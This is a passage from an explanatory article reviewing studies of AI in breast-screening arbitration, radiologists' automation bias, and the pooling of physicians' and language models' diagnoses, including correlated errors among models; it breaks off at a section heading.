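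If the original readers had agreed and no panel had reviewed the case, the simulation used the second reader's opinion whenever the AI disagreed. Suppose two radiologists called a mammogram normal in 2015 and Mia now flags it. The simulation cancels the recall, whether the flagged area is a tumour or a fold of skin. No arbitrator ever saw what the AI had flagged, so the method could not test whether the AI's findings would persuade one.

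Mia flagged 288 of the interval and next-round cancers in the records, and the simulation kept 64 of these recalls, or 22%. Sharma and colleagues thought real panels might do better, since some would accept correct findings that the original readers had missed. The real pairs in London kept about 24% of the AI's recalls of later cancers. The close match may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different AIs and centres, and the simulation would have produced 22% even if real arbitrators had accepted every correct flag.

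Stopping the calculation before arbitration misleads in the other direction, by overstating the gain from AI. Kelly and colleagues counted a cancer as detected if either the first reader or the AI flagged it, and found that replacing the second reader with AI raised detection by about 18% at services that arbitrate all recalls. The same method gives a gain of 17% at Warren and colleagues' two centres, but the gain was less than 3% after the arbitrating pairs had made their decisions.

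### How panels in Sweden and Germany treated an AI's flags

Panels in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women, made decisions that affected patients' care, whereas the London pairs knew that theirs would not. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram separately, and any of the three could send it to a panel of radiologists for a consensus discussion. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, one radiologist and the AI together detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists.

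Karin Dembrower and colleagues later studied how the panels had treated each kind of flag, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports their results. The panels discussed about 5,500 women and recalled 1,348. The last column of the table is the product of the other two, expressed as the number of cancers found per 1,000 flagged mammograms.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Panel recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
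|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet the women recalled on the AI's flag alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled on one radiologist's flag. This suggests that the panels demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags. This is rough evidence, because the cancer rate among recalled women also depends on how many were obvious cases.

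The third row may be the most surprising. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the panels recalled more than half of the women, but only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. The absence of an AI flag was good evidence that a woman did not have cancer, and the panels could have given it more weight.

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that panels rely less on an AI than on a fellow radiologist, which could hide some of the AI's benefits. They also note that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a person. At the time of their analysis, they did not know how many of the women the panels decided not to recall would develop interval cancers, so they could not yet measure under-reliance.

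In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists and an AI program called Transpara. Subtracting the results of double reading from those of all three readers shows that the AI sent another 861 women to the consensus panel, which recalled 149 of them (17%) and found ten cancers.

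Of every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, the German panel recalled 173 and found about 12 cancers, while the Swedish panels recalled 46 and found about ten. The studies used different AIs and the German result is based on only ten cancers in total, but the comparison gives little sign that the Swedish panels would have found many more cancers by recalling more of these women immediately. Some tumours may be too small or faint for further tests to confirm.

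Nine of the ten cancers that only Transpara found were invasive, and all nine were of a relatively slow-growing type. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that finding more such cancers may raise concerns about overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm. Transpara failed to flag 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have found the ten extra cancers but missed four or five others.

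### Trials of AI in routine screening

Radiologists accept a larger share of an AI's alerts when the alerts are rare. In another German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a "safety net" in the software alerted radiologists when they called a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The alert appeared in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations (under 1%). Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

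That is about 91 cancers per 1,000 alerts, roughly nine times the yield of the AI-only flags in Sweden. A radiologist who accepts half of these alerts isn't necessarily more trusting than a Swedish panel member, because the alerts are much more likely to be right than the Swedish flags. The radiologist also saw the alert just after reading the mammogram, before the case went to any panel. The study did not establish whether this made the alert more persuasive.

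In Scotland, the GEMINI study used a newer version of Mia in the screening of 10,889 women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the study's main way of using the AI found 10.4% more cancers than ordinary double reading, without recalling more women. It could also save up to 31% of the workload, and other ways of using the AI could save more. Caffrey's *The future of AI in breast screening* explains that the AI checked mammograms that the radiologists had already called normal. Pulse+IT, a digital health publication, notes that the researchers only simulated using the AI as a second reader. GEMINI therefore shows that an extra check can find cancers in practice, but not how arbitrators would treat an AI that had replaced a colleague.

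The strongest evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI as an adviser and randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without it. The AI system, Transpara, determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and showed them its findings as they read. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that the AI group did not do substantially worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These sensitivities are much higher than Warren and colleagues', partly because MASAI's figures do not count cancers found at the next screening round as missed.

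MASAI did not compare AI as an adviser with AI as a second reader, so it cannot show that advising radiologists early works better than leaving disputes to a panel. A British trial, EDITH, will test both approaches. The ISRCTN registry's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes three groups: ordinary double reading, AI as the second reader, and AI that sorts mammograms for one or two human readers. People will arbitrate disputes in every group. The researchers will record how many cases go to arbitration and how readers behave with different AIs and thresholds.

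Recruitment has begun in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Nearly 700,000 women should take part over three years. The first analysis will compare the numbers of cancers found and women recalled. Counting interval cancers among women the panels did not recall will take over three more years of follow-up.

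## Second readers who know or do not know that the first reader was an AI

The arbitrating pairs in London always knew which opinions came from the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) hid the source from radiologists in half of the cases.

The experiment used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI, Breast-SlimView, each read the images and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists served as second readers. Each read all 220 cases once, with one first reader's boxes on the images, and could accept the boxes, dismiss them or add new ones. The second reader's decision was final, without arbitration. The AI replaced one of the two readers but had no vote, so in practice it was an adviser.

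For every case on a second reader's list, a program randomly chose whether the boxes came from the AI or from one of the five radiologists, and whether the second reader would learn which. The boxes looked the same either way. Each second reader therefore had about 55 cases in each of the four combinations of source (AI or human) and disclosure (named or hidden).

Sossavi and colleagues chose the first reader at random to measure what a hospital would want to know, which is how replacing the human first reader with this AI would affect the accuracy of the final decision. That effect depends on both how good the AI is and how second readers treat it. To study the second readers' behaviour separately, the researchers also compared final decisions after first readings that were equally right or equally wrong. They tested the effect of disclosure by randomly naming or hiding the source of the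 first reading.

### What replacing the human reader did

The results count each breast separately, which gives 1,760 double readings.

| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the first reader alone | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Specificity of the first reader alone | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |

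Final decisions were significantly less accurate when the first reader was an AI. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to find about as many cancers as the average radiologist. At that setting, it wrongly flagged 28.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists. The second readers removed only some of the extra false alarms. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cancers, so the result applies to this AI at this setting.

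Sossavi and colleagues also estimated recall rates for ordinary screening, where about six women in a thousand have cancer. Their estimates were 20.8% after an AI and 16.8% after a radiologist, both several times the rate of about 4% in the London study. The second readers had no earlier mammograms to compare, and they were probably readier to suspect cancer because more than a third of the women in the test had it. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable than either rate, because both groups read under the same conditions.

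The published counts do not fully agree with the percentages for the first readers. The first readings were right in 74.7% of cases overall, but an even mix of this AI and these radiologists should have been right in about 79%. The discrepancy makes it uncertain how much the second readers improved on each source, but it does not affect the final figures.

### Equally right or wrong first opinions

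When the researchers held the first reader's correctness fixed, the result reversed. The odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high after an AI's reading as after a radiologist's (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). The ratio between correction rates is smaller than the odds ratio. If second readers corrected 40% of a radiologist's errors, for instance, an odds ratio of 2.14 would imply that they corrected about 59% of the AI's. Across AI and radiologist first readings combined, they corrected 213 of 446 errors, or 48%.

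Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as greater scrutiny of opinions that came from an AI. But the odds ratio combines cases in which second readers knew the source with cases in which they did not, and the paper does not give separate odds ratios. A radiologist who doesn't know that a box came from an AI cannot be checking it more carefully for that reason. If the effect was just as strong when the source was hidden, something about the AI's errors must explain it.

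The AI's errors may have been easier to spot. Most were false alarms, and two radiologists later worked out what the AI had probably reacted to in each one. The table covers the three kinds of mark for which the paper reports how often second readers rejected false alarms.

| What the AI marked | Marks in total | Marks that were not cancer | False alarms rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) | 33 | 33 | 63% |
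| Microcalcifications (fine calcium deposits) | 121 | 105 | 46% |
| Masses | 121 | 29 | 21% |

Second readers most often rejected marks on macrocalcifications, none of which was cancer, and rarely rejected marks on masses, about three-quarters of which were cancer. Radiologists would produce this pattern if they judged each mark by what was under it, regardless of who had drawn it. The paper has no similar breakdown for the human first readers. If their false alarms were mostly on masses and other shapes that look like cancer, second readers would have corrected fewer of them even if they trusted colleagues no more than the AI.

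Correlated errors could have the same effect. Two radiologists have similar training and may misjudge the same images, while an AI is more likely to misjudge cases that radiologists find easy. Second readers agreed with 92.8% of the radiologists' readings and 80.3% of the AI's, partly because the AI was wrong more often. Nobody read the cases without boxes, so the experiment cannot show which errors the second readers would have avoided on their own.

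In a cardiology trial, reviewers treated AI and human work differently without knowing which was which. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists checked a measurement of how well the heart pumps on 3,495 ultrasound scans. An AI had made the first measurement on about half of the scans, and a sonographer, a specialist in taking such images, had made it on the rest. The cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's measurements and 27.2% of the sonographers'. Their final figures in the AI group were also closer to those that cardiologists had recorded when the patients were originally treated, so they probably corrected the AI less because its first measurements were better, not just because they neglected to check.

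He and colleagues also asked the cardiologists to guess the source of each measurement. They were right 32% of the time, wrong 24% of the time and unsure about the rest, so the concealment worked reasonably well. Sossavi and colleagues report no such check. An experienced second reader may have inferred from a box around a harmless macrocalcification that no colleague had drawn it.

### What naming the source changed

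Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source of the first reading and 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). These shares are much lower than the 48% above because they count all readings, including those with no error to correct. Disclosing the source also made the final decision more accurate. The reported odds ratio of 1.42 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 80% with the source hidden and 85% with it named, a difference as large as that between having an AI and having a human as first reader.

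The abstract attributes the rise in corrections to second readers learning that the first reader was an AI. However, the two percentages also include the cases in which they learned that it was a radiologist, so disclosure might have made them better at correcting the AI, their colleagues or both. Because of the random choices, different radiologists could see the same AI boxes with and without the label. Comparing their corrections could have settled this, but the paper does not report that comparison.

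Before they started, the second readers worked through ten sample cases and received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and most common mistakes. A label would plausibly help because they could apply that knowledge only if they knew which boxes were the AI's. If this explanation is right, a hospital that announces that an AI read the images, without describing how it tends to fail, should expect a smaller benefit.

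### Correct marks that second readers dismissed

Second readers dismissed 13 of the roughly 155 correct AI marks on cancers that they saw, an under-reliance rate of about 8%. They never dismissed a colleague's correct mark. Without the 13 dismissals, final sensitivity after an AI would have been about 92%, slightly above the 90.7% after a radiologist. The lower final sensitivity after an AI was therefore entirely due to second readers ruling out cancers that the AI had found.

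Seven of the 13 dismissals occurred when the second reader knew that the mark came from an AI, and six when the source was hidden. This nearly even split suggests that the AI label did not cause the dismissals, as it would in algorithm aversion, though 13 is a small number. Four radiologists saw every case, so the dismissals may also involve fewer than 13 tumours. Most were small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. In one of the published examples, the AI had correctly marked a cancer in one breast but had also wrongly marked the other breast. As with the stray boxes in the London study, the visible mistake may have made the reader less likely to trust the correct mark.

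One author works for Hera-MI, which makes Breast-SlimView. The main result is unfavourable to that product, so there is little reason to suspect it of bias. The claim that radiologists check an AI particularly closely is more convenient for a company that sells one, and the evidence for it is weaker.

### Wrong suggestions with an AI label

Three years earlier, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had found in *Automation Bias in Mammography* that radiologists gave an AI too little scrutiny. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists were told an AI had suggested, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

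| Radiologists' experience | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. Even they were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion from the AI. Lack of confidence may have made the beginners more vulnerable to its errors. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the beginners gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten.

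These figures are not rates of over-reliance, because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion could still choose another wrong category, and some would have misjudged the same images without any advice. The experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether radiologists would have resisted the same wrong suggestions from a colleague.

The two experiments' results are compatible because they presented advice differently. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a complete answer, whereas the Strasbourg radiologists saw boxes and had to judge what was inside them. The supposed AI's first ten answers were all correct, which encouraged trust, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, while the Strasbourg second readers began with a list of the AI's typical mistakes. Breast-SlimView's errors were also genuine, and many were on features that a radiologist would recognise as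 harmless.

### Later experiments on automation bias

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), a larger study by some of the same researchers, found nearly the same result. Its 92 radiologists made 2,760 BI-RADS ratings and were right 78% of the time after a correct suggestion and 28% after a wrong one. Some first watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, which made no significant difference. A general warning gives a radiologist no way of telling which suggestion to doubt, so this finding is consistent with the benefit of disclosure in Strasbourg. Most of the 92 had never used such software, and more than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

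Experience protected readers more in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of scans as clear. When an AI falsely marked an aneurysm on those scans, they rated only 23% as clear. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear both times. The study had only 30 readings per group, but unlike the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, it measured how people judged the same images without advice.

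Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made the same comparison with ten British screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark correctly, the readers followed the AI, and their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They did not follow its incorrect marks on 14 healthy cases, where their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

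This difference helps explain why Sossavi and colleagues saw so little automation bias. Their second readers mainly dealt with false alarms, which show the radiologist where to look again, whereas with a missed cancer they have nothing to check. In Strasbourg, second readers corrected 49% of all false alarms but found only 20 (38%) of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed. Those figures combine AI and human first readers, and some of the missed cancers may have been invisible to anyone.

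Oddly, false alarms made the British readers more accurate. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy case in which the AI marked three areas and gave them suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, so the "false alarm" may have been fairly good advice. The boxes in London and Strasbourg had no scores that could have reassured readers in this way.

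Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers put more effort into avoiding missed cancers, since people can dismiss false alarms. The value of this advice may be limited, because second readers in Strasbourg accepted about half of all false alarms.

Showing radiologists the AI's answer only after they have made a judgment may not help much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after an initial reading, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. Both rates roughly halved when the researchers added heat maps showing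 the areas that most influenced the AI. Some of that improvement could be due to practice, because the radiologists were reading the same images for the third time, and heat maps had made no significant difference to the 92 radiologists in the earlier study.

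## Diagnosis by pooling the answers of physicians and language models

The radiologists in the screening studies made their final decisions after seeing an AI's or a colleague's opinion. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead used a formula to combine diagnoses that physicians and language models had made without seeing one another's answers. The models served as panel members rather than advisers, so the results show how well a mixed panel can perform when no member defers to another.

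The question was also more open-ended. A mammogram reader decides whether to recall a woman, whereas a physician whose patient has a cough and a fever must choose among many diseases. Two mammogram readers who are both wrong give the same answer, but two physicians who are both wrong often name different diseases, so agreement between physicians is much better evidence that they are right.

### Where the diagnoses came from

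The physicians' answers came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on written cases. Users write the cases from their own clinical work, describing a patient's symptoms, history and test results. An editorial board of licensed professionals approves each case and its correct diagnosis before anyone attempts it. Users then enter one diagnosis or a ranked list.

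The main analysis covered 2,133 cases and 40,762 answers from 3,669 physicians, or about 19 answers per case. Most of the physicians (59%) were residents, doctors still in training. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses in order.

Before merging these lists, the program had to match different names for the same diagnosis, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Zöller and colleagues used SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives each concept an identification number and lists its synonyms. The program standardised spelling, plurals and acronyms, then searched SNOMED CT for an exact match. It found one for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, it chose the entry closest in meaning, using a measure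 similar to the one in the tangram experiment.

The researchers checked the second method on diagnoses that the first had already matched, and the two gave the same result 99.4% of the time. This was a lenient test because those diagnoses were the easy ones.

### Merging ranked lists

The merging rule comes from *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), which used it to pool the diagnoses of physicians and students from the same platform. The first diagnosis on each list earns one point, the second earns half a point, the third earns a third of a point, and so on. The program adds up the points and puts the diagnosis with the highest total at the top of the panel's list.

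One case on the platform describes a 40-year-old woman with two weeks of worsening chest pain, a cough, a fever and shortness of breath. She is wheezing, her chest X-ray is normal, and her history mentions recent construction in Ohio. Construction can stir up the soil fungus that causes histoplasmosis, a lung infection. The following answers from two physicians and a model are invented.

| Diagnosis | Physician A | Physician B | Model | Total |
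|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histoplasmosis | 2nd (0.5) | 2nd (0.5) | 2nd (0.5) | 1.5 |
| Pneumonia | 1st (1) | | 3rd (0.33) | 1.33 |
| Pulmonary embolism | | 1st (1) | | 1 |
| Bronchitis | | | 1st (1) | 1 |

Histoplasmosis ranks first overall, although nobody listed it first. A vote on first choices alone would have produced a three-way tie. Barnett and colleagues found that the order of each list carries useful information. When they merged the answers of nine people with this rule, the top diagnosis was right in 70.3% of cases, compared with 62.3% when every listed diagnosis earned the same number of points.

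Zöller and colleagues also multiplied each member's points by a weight, which they calculated from a fifth of the cases and tested on the rest. Every member started with a weight of 1, and each case it got right added the fraction of the group that got that case wrong. In a group of three, a member gained two-thirds if it alone was right, one-third if one other member was also right, and nothing if all three were right. This favoured members who knew things the others didn't. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many had answered only a few cases.

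Weights can change the outcome. If the model in the example counted double, its first choice, bronchitis, would tie with histoplasmosis. Weighting improved accuracy in most of the comparisons, but mixed groups generally beat single physicians and single models even without it, so pooling can also help panels that have no answer key for calculating weights.

### How accurate the groups were

The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was among the first five on the list.

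| Who answered | Correct diagnosis in the top five |
|---|---|
| One physician | 51% |
| One model, weakest to strongest | 46% to 66% |
| Five models | 72% |
| Five physicians | 78% |
| One physician and the strongest model | between 66% and 76% |
| Five physicians and the strongest model | between 78% and 85% |

The figure for five models comes from an earlier version of the study, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2024), *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*. The ranges for mixed groups follow from the study's other results. Physicians and a model together were more accurate than either alone, so the lower limit is the accuracy of the better side. There is an upper limit because a diagnosis that neither side had in its top five cannot enter the top five of the merged list.

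Adding a model helped groups of every size from one physician to five. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little. A group that had one of the two best models in place of a physician did better than an all-physician group of the same size.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Together, the five models beat 85% of the physicians who had answered at least five cases. Yet five physicians did better as a group than five models, probably because the models' mistakes overlapped more.

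The top-five measure somewhat overstates the benefit of pooling. The models had to give five diagnoses, but physicians could give just one, and some did, so pooling filled the empty places on their lists. This can't explain the whole benefit, because adding a model also made the first diagnosis on the list more accurate.

The marking was probably strict as well. An answer that was slightly too general could have a different SNOMED number from the correct diagnosis and score nothing. Barnett and colleagues had a doctor judge the matches by hand, and found that 62.5% of individuals had the right answer among their first three diagnoses. In the newer study, only 51% had it among their first five. The cases and people differed, but the marking may explain some of the gap. It may also have counted some of the models' correct answers as wrong, which would exaggerate how often physicians found a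 diagnosis that the models had missed.

### When one side missed the diagnosis

When the strongest model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a single physician had it 30% of the time, and when the weakest model left it off, a single physician had it 38% of the time. When a physician missed the diagnosis, the models had it between 31% and 51% of the time.

Groups of five physicians were harder to improve by adding a model. They had the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed, but the models had it in only 17% to 32% of the cases that the groups missed.

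Zöller and colleagues conclude that mixing physicians and models works because they make different kinds of errors. Their wrong answers did differ, but the cases they missed overlapped more than they would by chance. A physician missed the diagnosis in 49% of cases and the strongest model in 34%. If these misses were independent, both would miss it in about 17% of cases, but both missed it in about 24%. For five physicians and the same model, the expected rate is 7% and the actual rate is 15%. Some cases were evidently hard for everyone. People and AIs also tended to err on the same cases in the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues.

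When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to name the same disease than two models that were both wrong. In a mixed group, the points for wrong answers were therefore spread across many diagnoses, while the points for right answers all went to one.

Suppose that two members each name the right diagnosis half the time, independently of each other. Both are right in 25% of cases, and both are wrong in another 25%. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so when the members agree they are right only half the time. On a question where two wrong answers match just one time in ten, members who agree are right 91% of the time.

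The researchers expect smaller gains in real clinics. The platform's editors may prefer instructive cases, leaving out very rare diseases and including too few of the simple complaints common in everyday practice. In each case, someone had also examined the patient and decided which facts to record, which is a large part of a physician's work.

### Physicians who could consult a model

A year earlier, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had tested AI as an adviser in a randomised trial, with much less success. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also consult GPT-4.

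For each case, the physicians gave up to three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps they would take. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the whole answer. The scores measure the quality of the reasoning, so a score of 75% does not mean that three-quarters of the diagnoses were right.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, although the interval was wide (2 to 30).

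The model's score comes from three attempts at each of six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined in advance. The physicians had to write their own prompts, and 58% used such models less than once a month, if at all. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test this or the other proposed explanations, such as physicians sticking to their first impressions.

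Later results suggest that how the advice reaches the physician matters. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave the same cases to 70 other physicians. They set up a version of GPT-4 to produce its own analysis, compare it with the physician's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first and then consulted it improved from 75% to 82%. The model alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract.

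*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language model* reports a similar pattern for AMIE, a medical model from Google. Clinicians listed the correct diagnosis among their first ten in 36.1% of cases without help and 51.7% with AMIE, while AMIE alone listed it in 59.1%. In both experiments, advice closed more than half of the gap between people and the model. People with advice did not outperform the model in either experiment, but the mixed groups in the pooling study outperformed both physicians and models.

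### What advice loses

In a pooled panel, a model's first choice always adds to the total, even if no one finds it convincing. When a model advises a physician instead, its answer counts only if the physician accepts it, and the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets usually rejected correct advice that contradicted them.

Pooling also protects correct human answers. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians working with a diagnostic AI sometimes abandoned a correct first diagnosis for the AI's wrong suggestion. A pooling formula would still have counted their first diagnosis.

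Physicians' answers can also influence the AI. In the group that answered first, Everett and colleagues had physicians paste their own answers into the chat along with the case. They instructed the model to analyse the case before considering those answers, but its analysis still seemed to lean towards what the physician had written. A panel that wants a separate opinion from a language model should therefore withhold the other members' answers until the model has given its own.

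The advantage of pooling depends on how often the AI is right. Berger and colleagues compared people who received AI advice with a method in which a person and the AI judged separately and a second person broke ties. The tie-breaker method was 10.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Overall, it was about 4.5 points more accurate because the AI was usually right. The gain was largest for the least accurate people (8 points) and smallest for the most accurate (1.9 points). The method required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

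Advice can make people's errors less alike, unlike in the copying model at the start. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, people who had AI help during the task made fewer errors in common than people without it. When the researchers grouped individual answers into simulated committees, majority voting improved accuracy more among the people who had received help. This may be because the AI corrected mistakes that most people make, leaving mainly those specific to individuals. A panel could therefore benefit from both advice and pooling if members see the advice separately and do not simply copy it.

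A hospital that pools diagnoses would still depend on how physicians respond to advice, because the physician treating the patient would receive the merged list as a recommendation. Zöller and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether physicians would follow such a list. The physician in the example might well dismiss histoplasmosis, since no member of the panel had put it first.

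### Language models that share mistakes

A panel gains less from adding several language models when those models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both had answered wrongly.

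| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this overlap is natural, because a good exam question includes a wrong option that tempts people too. But the overlap has the same effect on a panel whatever its cause. If two models are each right half the time, and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the answer they agree on is right only 62.5% of the time. That figure would be 75% if they chose among the wrong options at random, and it was 91% in the earlier example, where wrong answers rarely matched.

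Using models from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. On Helm, two models from the same company were only about two percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer than otherwise similar models from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that one pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had publicly described a connection between them. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

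The same researchers simulated job applications to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Many of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so the difference doesn't measure error alone. It does show that an applicant ranked low by one firm's model is less likely to get an interview at the next firm than if the rankings were independent.

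Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

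In the simplest version, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

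Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They warn that this could undermine juries of language models, because the models would tend to make the same errors.

Similarity also affects how one model judges another. When a large model from the Qwen family marked free-text answers, it rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Models acting as judges also favoured similar models outside their own families, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. An AI that chairs a panel or settles its disputes could therefore give too much credit to members that make the same mistakes it does.

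Recent models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The study attributes the gap to correlated errors. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may also have lowered the majority's score, and with 15 models, at least one will sometimes be right by luck.

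Pooling the language models' answers improved the list of possible diagnoses but not the first diagnosis on it. In the 2024 version of the pooling study, Claude 3 Opus alone had the correct diagnosis in its top five in 65.0% of cases. Adding GPT-4 raised this to 69.8%, adding Gemini Pro raised it to 71.3%, and adding the last two models raised it only to 71.8%. The first diagnosis was correct in 48.2% of cases for all five models together and 48.7% for Claude alone.

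A panel that wants several AIs should therefore choose them by testing them on past cases with known answers. A slightly weaker second AI can add more than the second most accurate one if it fails on different cases from the first. The weights in the pooling study follow the same principle.

### What physicians could add to newer models

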